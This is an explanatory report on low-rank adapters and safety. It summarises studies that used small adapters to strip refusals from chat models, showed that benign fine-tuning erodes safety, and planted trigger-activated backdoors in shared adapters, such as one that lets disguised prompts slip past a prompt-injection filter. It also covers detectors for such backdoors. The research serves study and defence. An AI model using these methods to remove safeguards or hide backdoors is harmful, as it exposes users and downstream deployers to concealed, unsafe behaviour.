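# Low-rank fine-tuning as a tool for removing or installing safety behavior

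## What is a low-rank adapter, and what does safety training change in a model?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to retrain a large language model with fewer computing resources. Training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts only a small set of added numbers, called the low-rank adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021) so that one large model could serve many purposes without a full copy for each. People now use adapters to specialize general models for medicine, law or finance, among many other uses.

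Adapters matter for safety because they can change how a model behaves as well as what it is good at. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that an adapter can undo most of that training, and other researchers have used adapters to plant hidden behavior or restore refusals. Researchers disagree about whether the ease of making these changes means that safety training is superficial. The answer depends on what safety training does to a model and what an adapter can change.

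### How a model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. To do this, it converts the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies the lists by large grids of numbers called matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. The weights hold what the model has learned, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them.

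In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text well and has absorbed a great deal of information, but this training isn't designed to make it refuse anything. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a base model as having no refusal behavior at all.

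Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller, selected dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write example replies, and training makes those replies more probable, token by token. Safety examples pair a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's email, with a refusal.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and a second model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it began. Constitutional AI replaces some of the human labor by having a model criticize answers against written principles. Direct preference optimization omits the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

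All of these methods train what the model writes, and none is designed to remove information from it. After safety training, the model will probably refuse a harmful request, but the knowledge needed for a harmful answer may remain in its weights.

### Refusal, inability and outside blocks

A safeguard can make a model refuse, make it unable to help, or block its output before it reaches anyone. The type of safeguard determines what tampering with the weights can achieve.

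OpenAI used two of these safeguards in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered certain harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the pretraining data and later taught the models to refuse unsafe prompts. Filtering is meant to limit what the model can do, since a model that never saw the material has less to reveal if it stops refusing. But filtering can reduce a model's knowledge without removing it. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI roughly halving several biology-related datasets. Someone who fine-tunes the model can also try to teach it the filtered material, but has to find that material first.

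A block outside the model leaves the model itself unchanged. It is usually a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt or the model's reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Guards can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained classifiers of 400 million parameters to screen prompts and compared them with a general model of 8 billion parameters that was only given instructions for judging them. The small classifiers did better on prompts like those in their training data. But they flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, against 2–3% for the larger model, and trailed it by 8–23 percentage points on prompts written to slip past safeguards. An adapter on the main model doesn't change the guard, but a person with a private copy of the main model can run it without one.

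### The formula

Take one weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns. An adapter replaces it with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W' is the matrix that the adapted model uses. B is a tall, thin matrix with m rows and r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows and n columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The designer fixes two numbers in advance: the adapter's rank r, which is a whole number, and the constant α, which scales the update. A reduces the layer's n input numbers to r numbers, B expands those to m, and the layer adds the result to W's output.

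Training changes A and B and leaves W frozen. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is initially zero and the adapted model produces the same outputs as the original.

Full fine-tuning of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix adjusts 67,108,864 numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers in B and the same number in A. The total is 262,144, or 0.39% of the original count. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. A model has many such matrices, and the designer chooses which ones get an adapter.

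The main reason to freeze W is to save memory and computation. Training software has to keep a gradient (the direction in which to nudge) for every weight it adjusts, along with running averages of past gradients, often at higher precision than the weights. Frozen weights need none of this. On GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments that the AI company published in September 2025, puts the arithmetic in a training pass with an adapter at slightly more than two thirds of that in full fine-tuning.

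Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a task requires is much simpler than the matrix it changes, which would allow a small adapter to work. In their tests, a rank of one or two was often enough. They did not expect this to hold for every task, and wrote that retraining the whole model could well beat a small adapter if the new task were in a language absent from pretraining.

### Rank, directions and size

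The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can act. With rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. The adapter multiplies B's column by how far the input points along A's row, and adds the result to the output. If the input is at right angles to A's row, the adapter adds nothing. A rank-16 adapter adds up at most 16 such column-row pairs, while an unrestricted update to the 8,192-wide matrix could have 8,192.

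Any matrix can be split into pairs of singular directions, one for input and one for output. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how much the matrix stretches an input along the input direction. The convention is to list the pairs from the largest singular value to the smallest. The rank of the matrix is the number of pairs with a nonzero singular value.

A low rank does not limit the size of the update. Multiplying every entry of B by ten makes the update ten times as large without changing its rank. Hu and colleagues measured sizes in one middle layer of GPT-3, using the square root of the sum of squared entries. The original matrix measured 61.95, an update of rank 4 measured 6.91, and an update of rank 64 measured 3.57, about half as large despite having sixteen times the rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) attributes this to the division by r in the scaling formula,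 which makes the size of an update depend mainly on α.

The same measurement shows that an update can be small overall but large in the few directions it changes. Along the four directions that the rank-4 update used, the original matrix had a size of 0.32. The update was more than twenty times as large in those directions, though its overall size was only about a ninth of the matrix's. Hu and colleagues concluded that the adapter amplified features that the model had already learned but barely used. They reported the figures for a single layer, so the exact ratio should not carry much weight.

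Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters change a model's weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the strongest singular directions of models' weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to existing directions, while adapters introduced strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that were unlike any single direction of the original matrix. Scaling down the intruder dimensions after training restored much of the general language ability the models had lost and kept nearly all of the new skill. At very high rank, the intruder dimensions disappeared.

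This can be consistent with the finding that adapters amplify what is already in the model, because a new direction can be a blend of hundreds of old ones without closely resembling any of them.

### A file that can come off again

An adapter can be stored in its own file, separate from the model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues stored one in 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred specialized versions that share one copy of the model therefore take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. Lermen and colleagues compare adapters to software plugins. Arazzi and colleagues count hundreds of thousands of them on public hubs, where people download adapters that strangers trained on data nobody else can inspect.

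While the adapter stays separate from the base model, its owner can load it, unload it or swap it for another. *Tina* (2025), a project that trained small reasoning models with low-rank adapters, notes that the reasoning behavior can be turned on or off without keeping several full models. A server can also keep one base model in memory with many adapters and use different adapters for different users.

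The owner can instead merge the adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once, saving the result as an ordinary weight matrix, and discarding the adapter. The merged model runs as fast as the original. Anyone who still has A and B can subtract (α/r)BA to recover W, apart from rounding error. Someone who receives only the merged weights has no separate adapter to remove and needs the original model to see what changed.

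Attaching an adapter requires access to the weights, which developers grant in different ways. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train, attach or merge an adapter on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see it. Lermen and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall a published model that later turns out to be dangerous.

Fine-tuning through a provider's interface is different because the customer only uploads examples, while the provider does the training and keeps the weights. The provider can screen the examples, test the resulting model, put a safety filter in front of it and close the customer's account. These measures can catch misuse but don't guarantee that the provider will catch it. Lermen and colleagues cite 2023 work in which researchers used a tiny dataset to weaken a model's safety training through OpenAI's interface, and found that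 even harmless data could weaken it.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Adapters perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning on most ordinary tasks, and recent work has made it fairly clear when they do. Their effects on safety therefore matter in practice.

Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 for Llama and Qwen models, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately in every condition. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters performed the same as full fine-tuning. They did worse when the data held more information than the adapter could store, and in some runs that processed many examples per step. They also did worse when the researchers adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

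A year later, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) made a larger comparison, using nine models and four commercial datasets, and found a consistent but very small gap between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower prediction error in all 72 pairings, but the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. The gap narrowed as models grew, from 0.008 units of error at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. Raising the rank beyond about 64 brought little further improvement.

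Adapters can look weaker than full fine-tuning partly because they are carelessly tuned. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* notes that they are more sensitive to the learning rate. In prompt-screening experiments by Alderete and colleagues, full fine-tuning led by two to three percentage points at conventional learning rates. For one of their two model types, the researchers also used the same search to choose both learning rates, and the lead disappeared.

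Reinforcement learning suits adapters especially well because it gives the model little information to store. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate every token of every example, whereas in the common forms of reinforcement learning it writes a whole answer and receives one score, which carries roughly one bit of information. Thinking Machines calculates that training on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each, provides some 320,000 bits in total. Even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store them in. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning.

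*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) pushed this to an extreme. Its adapter can only recombine a matrix's strongest existing singular directions, and many matrices share the same few trained numbers. With 13 such numbers and reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters reached 91% on grade-school math problems. It is unclear how much the model improved, because the paper gives the untrained score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in its results table. The average over six math tests is a better guide. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Qwen models may have met similar problems in pretraining, so the training may have brought out an existing skill more than it taught a new one.

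Low-rank adapters do not always match full fine-tuning. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics. A rank-1 adapter scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs, but a rank-128 adapter scored only 4.7%. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at that rank with the same base model, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the discrepancy to the training recipe as a whole. On a set of logic puzzles, in a single run, their adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning 19.1%.

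Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and office tasks. Preference training is the closest of these methods to safety training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports a study in which RLHF through adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used far less memory. The counting argument predicts this result, because a preference score also carries little information per answer. The argument gives no reason to think that training a model away from refusal would need a larger adapter.

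## How much refusal can a small adapter remove, and what does the model lose?

A small adapter can remove nearly all of a chat model's refusals. The model usually keeps its knowledge, but its answers may get worse. A test that only counts refusals cannot detect this decline in quality. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but how much depends on the data, the model and how researchers measure harm.

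### The Llama 2-Chat experiment

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in 2023 in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had invested heavily in safety training, including RLHF and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Lermen and colleagues tested whether someone with a copy of the model could undo this training by fine-tuning the model. They generated artificial examples of harmful requests with compliant replies and trained adapters on them. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples.

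The researchers tested the adapted models on two lists of harmful requests. The first was AdvBench, an existing list of 520 requests, which they found too repetitive. It had 24 variations on a single question about making a bomb, and it neglected large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. So they built their own list, RefusalBench, whose main part has 783 requests in seven categories, including hate speech, misinformation and hacking. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of these (95%). With the adapter, it refused 5 (0.6%), with no more than two in any category. On AdvBench, the adapted model refused 5 of the 520.

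The change also extended to copyrighted text, a subject the training examples had not covered. With 103 requests on that subject added to the test, the adapted model still refused only 1.9% of all 886 requests.

Prompting alone removed much less refusal. When Lermen and colleagues gave the original models a simple jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), the models still refused 35–55% of the AdvBench requests. With the same prompt, the adapted 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none.

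The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". For the main result, a person also read all 886 replies, and the researchers added any refusals the search had missed, so the count of five is fairly reliable. They did not score the replies for accuracy, though, and a reply that isn't a refusal can still be wrong or useless.

They also checked whether the model had become less capable in general. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62% to 63%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, it rose from 82% to 83%. Mistral's Mixtral model lost less than one percentage point on each test after similar training. Both tests have the model pick from a list of answers, so they don't measure whether its writing got worse.

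Lermen and colleagues published a few sample replies but withheld the adapted model, the training examples and the exact method, so that nobody could misuse the model or easily make another. They thought the models of the time posed limited risks but expected later ones to be far more dangerous, for example in cybersecurity and biological weapons. They strongly recommended that developers test what fine-tuning can do to a model before deciding to release its weights.

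### Larger and newer models

Fine-tuning still removes refusals from newer models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Their software can train either an adapter or all of a model's weights, so the results concern fine-tuning in general. They also removed refusals without training, by editing the weights directly.

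Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology questions. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. The models' knowledge, which the researchers measured with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, hardly changed. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards.

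Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by its compliance rate to estimate how much dangerous help it would give. To illustrate with round figures, a model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. A model with 55% accuracy would score only 0.52 at the higher rate. The researchers call the difference between a model's scores before and after its refusals are removed the safety gap, and found that it widened as models grew. A large model that refuses well may look as safe as a small one, but it can give more dangerous help once its refusals are removed.

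Fine-tuning did make the models worse at writing answers, which the multiple-choice questions did not measure. On harmless trivia questions, another language model usually rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals'. The loss was smaller in larger models. Directly editing the weights removed refusals without a comparable loss, which suggests that the damage came from the fine-tuning rather than from the loss of refusals. The Llama 2-Chat experiment could have caused a similar loss that did not show up in the MMLU and HellaSwag scores.

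*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports training adapters on only ten harmful examples. Afterwards, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model is judged to answer) was above 70% on all three tests for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 72–79% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. These models kept more of their refusals than Llama 2-Chat had, but the two studies used different training data and tests.

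The most capable open-weight models of 2026 are much larger, and published measurements often describe them before any tampering. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gave several of them tools and asked them to carry out malicious tasks. Kimi K3 fully refused 70% of 194 direct requests, GLM-5.2 refused 72% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused 59%. These tasks differ too much from RefusalBench to compare the rates with Llama 2-Chat's 95%. But the results show that a current model may accept many harmful tasks before anyone trains an adapter, so a removal experiment has to test the original model on the same tasks.

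Independent testers also examine capability directly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes for AI testing, focused on what the model could do in cybersecurity. Such tests are relevant to refusal removal because they help establish which capabilities the refusals blocked.

### Losing refusals by accident

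Fine-tuning a model for ordinary work can also unintentionally weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They collected 330 requests that the companies' rules prohibit, had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and reported the share that received a 5.

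They then trained the models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Two other harmless datasets also made the models less safe. Training on just ten openly harmful examples instead raised the share to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for Llama.

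Qi and colleagues changed all of Llama's weights in these experiments, but adapters can have the same effect. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that ordinary adapters and several variants weakened the safety of every model tested, even when the training data contained no harmful content.

Later results are more mixed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after adapter training on harmless data. But when harmful questions and answers made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate was 94–96%.

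For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada trained adapters for four models on five harmless datasets. They tested the models with 1,840 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the replies. After training on grade-school math, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful replies to 8.5% of prompts, down from 27%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure rose from 5.1% to 6.9%.

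The models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes through the data, then became safer again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why. Qi and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the share of replies rated most harmful fell from 31.8% after one pass through the Alpaca dataset to 23% after five. They suspected that too much training had made the model worse at answering harmful requests. If so, part of the apparent recovery in safety may be a loss of ability.

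*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys several proposed explanations for the accidental loss of safety behavior. Some concern the model. For example, safety training may affect only the first few words of a reply or a small share of the weights. Others concern the fine-tuning data, such as how closely it resembles the examples from the original safety training.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer an explanation of the second kind. They argue that harmless data can be dangerous if it trains a model to answer requests it would have refused. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. Training on a helpful answer to such a request pushes the model from refusing toward answering, just as training on a harmful example does. The model might learn only to answer that kind of harmless request, or it might become less likely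 to refuse requests in general.

To test this, the researchers reworded harmless instructions so that a model became more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. A safety classifier flagged none of the examples. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and graded replies to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On AdvBench, the models averaged 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions, 2.08 to 2.82 after training on the reworded ones, and 4.59 to 4.74 after training on openly harmful data.

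The researchers also varied how strongly the reworded instructions provoked refusals, while keeping the answers and the amount of training the same. The trained model's average harm score was 1.07 when the original model refused 6% of the instructions and 2.03 when it refused 88%.

Training on instructions that provoked refusals did little to remove refusal when the model could learn a shortcut. One comparison used two sets of instructions, and the original model refused more than 90% of each. The words that triggered the refusals always appeared in the same place in the first set, but their position varied in the second. The model answered 5% of AdvBench requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to ignore a predictable position in the first case and became less inclined to refuse in the second. They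 ran each condition only once, but the difference is large.

This could explain some of the disagreement about harmless data, since training a model on requests it already answers would do little to change its refusals. It also means a company cannot rule out safety loss by screening its training data for harmful content. It is unclear how often this happens by accident, because Wang and colleagues designed their data to have this effect, and two other datasets they built on the same idea had weaker effects.

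### Are adapters riskier than full fine-tuning?

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that training with an adapter disturbed a model's safety training more than full fine-tuning did, even though an adapter changes far fewer numbers. They studied LLaVA, a family of models that take both images and text. Its developers had built it by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text-only chat model, on conversations about images and other data. LLaVA was available in two sizes, each with an adapter-trained version and a fully fine-tuned version trained on the same data.

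The researchers gave the models text-only harmful requests from AdvBench and the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest, and counted a request as answered if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in the LLaVA training data as unsafe, and the researchers also trained new versions without the harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered.

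| Model | 7 billion, AdvBench | 7 billion, XSTest | 13 billion, AdvBench | 13 billion, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Vicuna | 3.3% | 9.5% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Adapter | 10.6% | 31.0% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Adapter, cleaned data | 6.0% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

With the original data, the adapter versions answered more harmful requests in all four comparisons, though their scores for general helpfulness were similar. With the cleaned data, most of the difference disappeared, and the adapter versions did better in two comparisons and worse in the other two. The largest remaining gap, for the 13-billion-parameter models on XSTest, was eight requests out of 200.

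Zong and colleagues suggest that adapters picked up the harmful examples more easily because they learn more readily from a small number of examples. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the comparison covers one family of models and how the developers trained each version could also matter. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate generally increased accidental safety loss, so a fair comparison would have to choose the learning rate for each method with equal care, just as on ordinary tasks.

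The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found may be another reason. They seem to have weakened general language ability, and if they also weaken refusals, adapters could do more harm than full fine-tuning does. But that experiment did not measure refusals, so this explanation would need a separate test.

The evidence is too limited to call adapters inherently more dangerous than full fine-tuning. Experiments on Llama 2-Chat show that both methods can remove most refusals when someone deliberately trains on harmful examples. The clearer difference is that a person with modest equipment can do this training with an adapter.

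### When a missing refusal is not useful help

Studies of refusal removal often report an attack success rate, but they define success in different ways. The simplest method counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Qi and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4's grades on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it on Alpaca. The phrase search counted 44.6% of replies as harmful, while GPT-4 gave its highest harm score to 31.8%.

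Their examples show that a phrase search can both overcount and undercount harmful replies. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that found no such link. The reply contained no refusal phrase, so the search counted it as harmful. In another case, the model gave instructions for smuggling, but the search counted the reply as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal".

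A model can also have a high attack success rate while giving weak answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 94% of replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but many offered limited help, and the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5.

Using a language model or a trained classifier as the judge avoids some of these errors and introduces others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions until it answered almost everything with a single letter. It also answered unsafe prompts this way, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27% to 48.7%, although the model had mainly lost the ability to write a coherent answer.

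The choice of prompts can also change the conclusion. After the same researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math, it looked safer than the original on one list of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. A single benchmark is therefore weak evidence for small changes in safety, though it can still detect a collapse like the one in Llama 2-Chat.

A fine-tuned model may be damaged even when its replies read as harmful. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1. It refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, but it no longer reasoned before answering, and its replies were much worse.

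A model that doesn't refuse may still be unable to answer, because it never learned the relevant facts or is too small to use them. This can make weak models look resistant to tampering, and *TamperBench* (2026) attributes the lower harm scores of small models to lower capability rather than stronger safety. If a developer filtered a model's pretraining data, someone who removes its refusals may get instructions that are fluent and confident but wrong.

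### What a fair test must include

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines successful removal as getting a model to comply with harmful requests while keeping its general capability. Testing this requires measuring both compliance and capability in the same model before and after training.

A model's willingness to comply is the easiest part to test. The requests should match the danger in question, since whether a model will write an insult reveals little about whether it will help with biological weapons. An automated judge should read the whole reply, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Both versions of the model must receive the same requests and background instructions, because those instructions can change how often a model refuses.

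The model's knowledge needs a separate test, so Dombrowski and colleagues give it harmless multiple-choice questions and check which answer it assigns the highest probability. This gives a result even when the model would have written a refusal. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than explaining a procedure, and knowledge of harmless facts may not carry over to a dangerous task, so Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their estimate could be too high.

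The tester should also have the model write full answers to harmless questions and should check that its replies to harmful ones are coherent. If quality has fallen, the cause may be clumsy training, and someone more skilled might remove the refusals with less damage. One failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from fine-tuning.

The most direct test would give the model realistic dangerous tasks and have experts check whether its answers were correct and usable. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that did this, and they pointed out that publishing one could be a security risk. Public studies therefore give much better evidence about how often a model stops refusing than about how much real harm it could then help someone do.

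## Can a shared adapter carry a hidden backdoor, and can it be found?

A shared adapter can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers have trained thousands of backdoored adapters, and such adapters can still do their stated tasks well. Several detectors find nearly all the backdoors they were built to find but often do much worse on other kinds. The main tests used adapters that researchers had made for the purpose, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on adapters from a public hub.

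### How a backdoor reaches a user

A stranger trains an adapter for some stated task and uploads it to a hub such as Hugging Face. A user downloads it, merges it with a model they already trust, and uses the result. The user can check that the base model is genuine by comparing its files with the developer's, but has no similar check for the adapter, whose training data they cannot see.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face held more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) notes that people often use downloaded adapters after only a quick check.

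Lelle's main example is a security filter. Some attackers write prompts to override an AI application's instructions, and a developer might download an adapter that lets a small model recognize these prompts. If the adapter has a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger phrase can get past the filter, which works normally for everyone else.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Lelle trained filters of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A clean adapter and one with a fully working backdoor each classified 95.7% of 116 standard test prompts correctly. But when the trigger phrase came before each of the 60 malicious prompts in the test, the backdoored adapter labeled all of them harmless.

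An accuracy test can reveal a backdoor only if the test prompts happen to contain its trigger. Ordinary use may expose an adapter that makes a model misbehave without a trigger.

Guessing the trigger is hard, partly because a model may not learn the exact phrase the attacker chose. Lelle's phrase cited a technical standard. In the most heavily poisoned Qwen filter, other citations from the same series triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards did so 17% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same kind of data instead responded to the common word at the start of the phrase. Two of its three backdoored adapters let through most malicious prompts that followed almost any phrase beginning with that word.

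Backdoors can also survive when a user combines adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes merging a backdoored adapter with a harmless one trained for a useful task. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model refused 98–99% of 99 harmful test prompts before the merge and 9–10% after it. Its accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions fell by only about one percentage point, so a user who checked only that task would have had little reason for suspicion.

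The same experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is uninformative because that model refused at most 2% of the prompts before the merge. The results also omit the merged models' refusal rates without the trigger, so they show that the harmful behavior survived but not how well it was hidden.

Planting a backdoor through an adapter does not always work. An earlier study had attacked AI agents using models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. When the same survey tried to reproduce that attack on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, adapters did not plant the backdoor effectively.

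### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Checking only an adapter's weights avoids having to guess the trigger or run the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) based such a detector on the idea that a backdoor is often a simple rule connecting a trigger to a fixed response. They expected learning such a rule to concentrate the weight update in a few directions, while an ordinary task would spread it more evenly.

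Their detector examines one late attention layer. The layer has four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. For each projection, the detector computes the adapter's update BA and its singular values, σ₁ to σᵣ. It then calculates five statistics:

- The largest singular value, σ₁.
- The overall size of the update.
- The concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is the largest singular value's share of the total.
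- The entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to σᵢ. It is high when the singular values are similar and low when a few dominate.
- The kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest.

For example, an update with four equal singular values has a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration rises to 0.70 and the entropy falls to 0.94.

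Five statistics from each of four projections give 20 numbers. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags an adapter if its score is above a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built each detector using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

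The result is strong, but the test was narrow because the backdoored adapters used only two triggers, and both appeared in the training set as well as the test set. The most useful statistic for detecting a backdoor was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a hub would need a labeled collection of clean and backdoored adapters for every base model it covered.

### Do all backdoors leave the same mark?

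Lelle's detector also looks for backdoors in the weights, but relies on a different sign. It measures the size of the update to each of the model's 196 adapted matrices, corrects for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates the standard deviation of those sizes, which shows how unevenly training changed the model.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 backdoored adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones, but the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean value.

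In Lelle's experiment, measures of how much the largest singular values dominated did little better than chance, though they are close to the main idea behind the other detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the update was one of their least useful statistics. The disagreement may come from differences in the backdoors or in the matrices they examined. Either way, it is evidence that backdoors don't all leave the same mark.

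Lelle's measure also failed to transfer to other models. Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The standard deviation scored 1 on the small Qwen model but only about 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the 19 measures Lelle tried on the larger model scored above 0.70. On that model, the random choices at the start of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did.

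On the Llama model, the standard deviation scored 0.56, while four other measures scored 1. But that test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A measure unrelated to backdoors would perfectly separate so few adapters by chance about one time in ten, and Lelle compared many measures.

The detection threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to adapters of other ranks, it missed all three backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32. A user can usually read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but would need a separate threshold for each rank.

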